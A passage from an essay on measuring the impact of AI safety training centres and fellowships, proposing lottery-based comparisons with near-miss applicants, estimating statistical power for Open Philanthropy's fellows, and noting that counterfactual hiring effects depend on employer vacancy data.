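As with thesis submissions, the most useful comparison is with applicants who nearly got in. A centre could make the two groups equally strong by ranking its applicants as usual, accepting the clearly strongest, and drawing lots among those it can't separate. A large enough difference between those who won the draw and those who lost it would then probably be due to the centre.

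Philanthropic funders are even better placed to make this comparison because they reject so many applicants. Suppose Open Philanthropy compared all 41 of its fellows with 41 finalists who just missed out, and half of the finalists now worked on AI safety. The formula used earlier for York's students gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so about 72% of the fellows would have to work on safety before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. The comparison could detect a large effect but not a modest one, and the fellows may have been slightly better candidates to begin with. Several funders could get a more precise answer by pooling their records.

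None of these comparisons would show whether a graduate took a job that somebody equally good would otherwise have done. Finding out would require employers such as the UK AI Security Institute to disclose how many suitable people they turn away and how long their vacancies stay open. If they reject dozens of good candidates for every post, training more will add little until there are more jobs.
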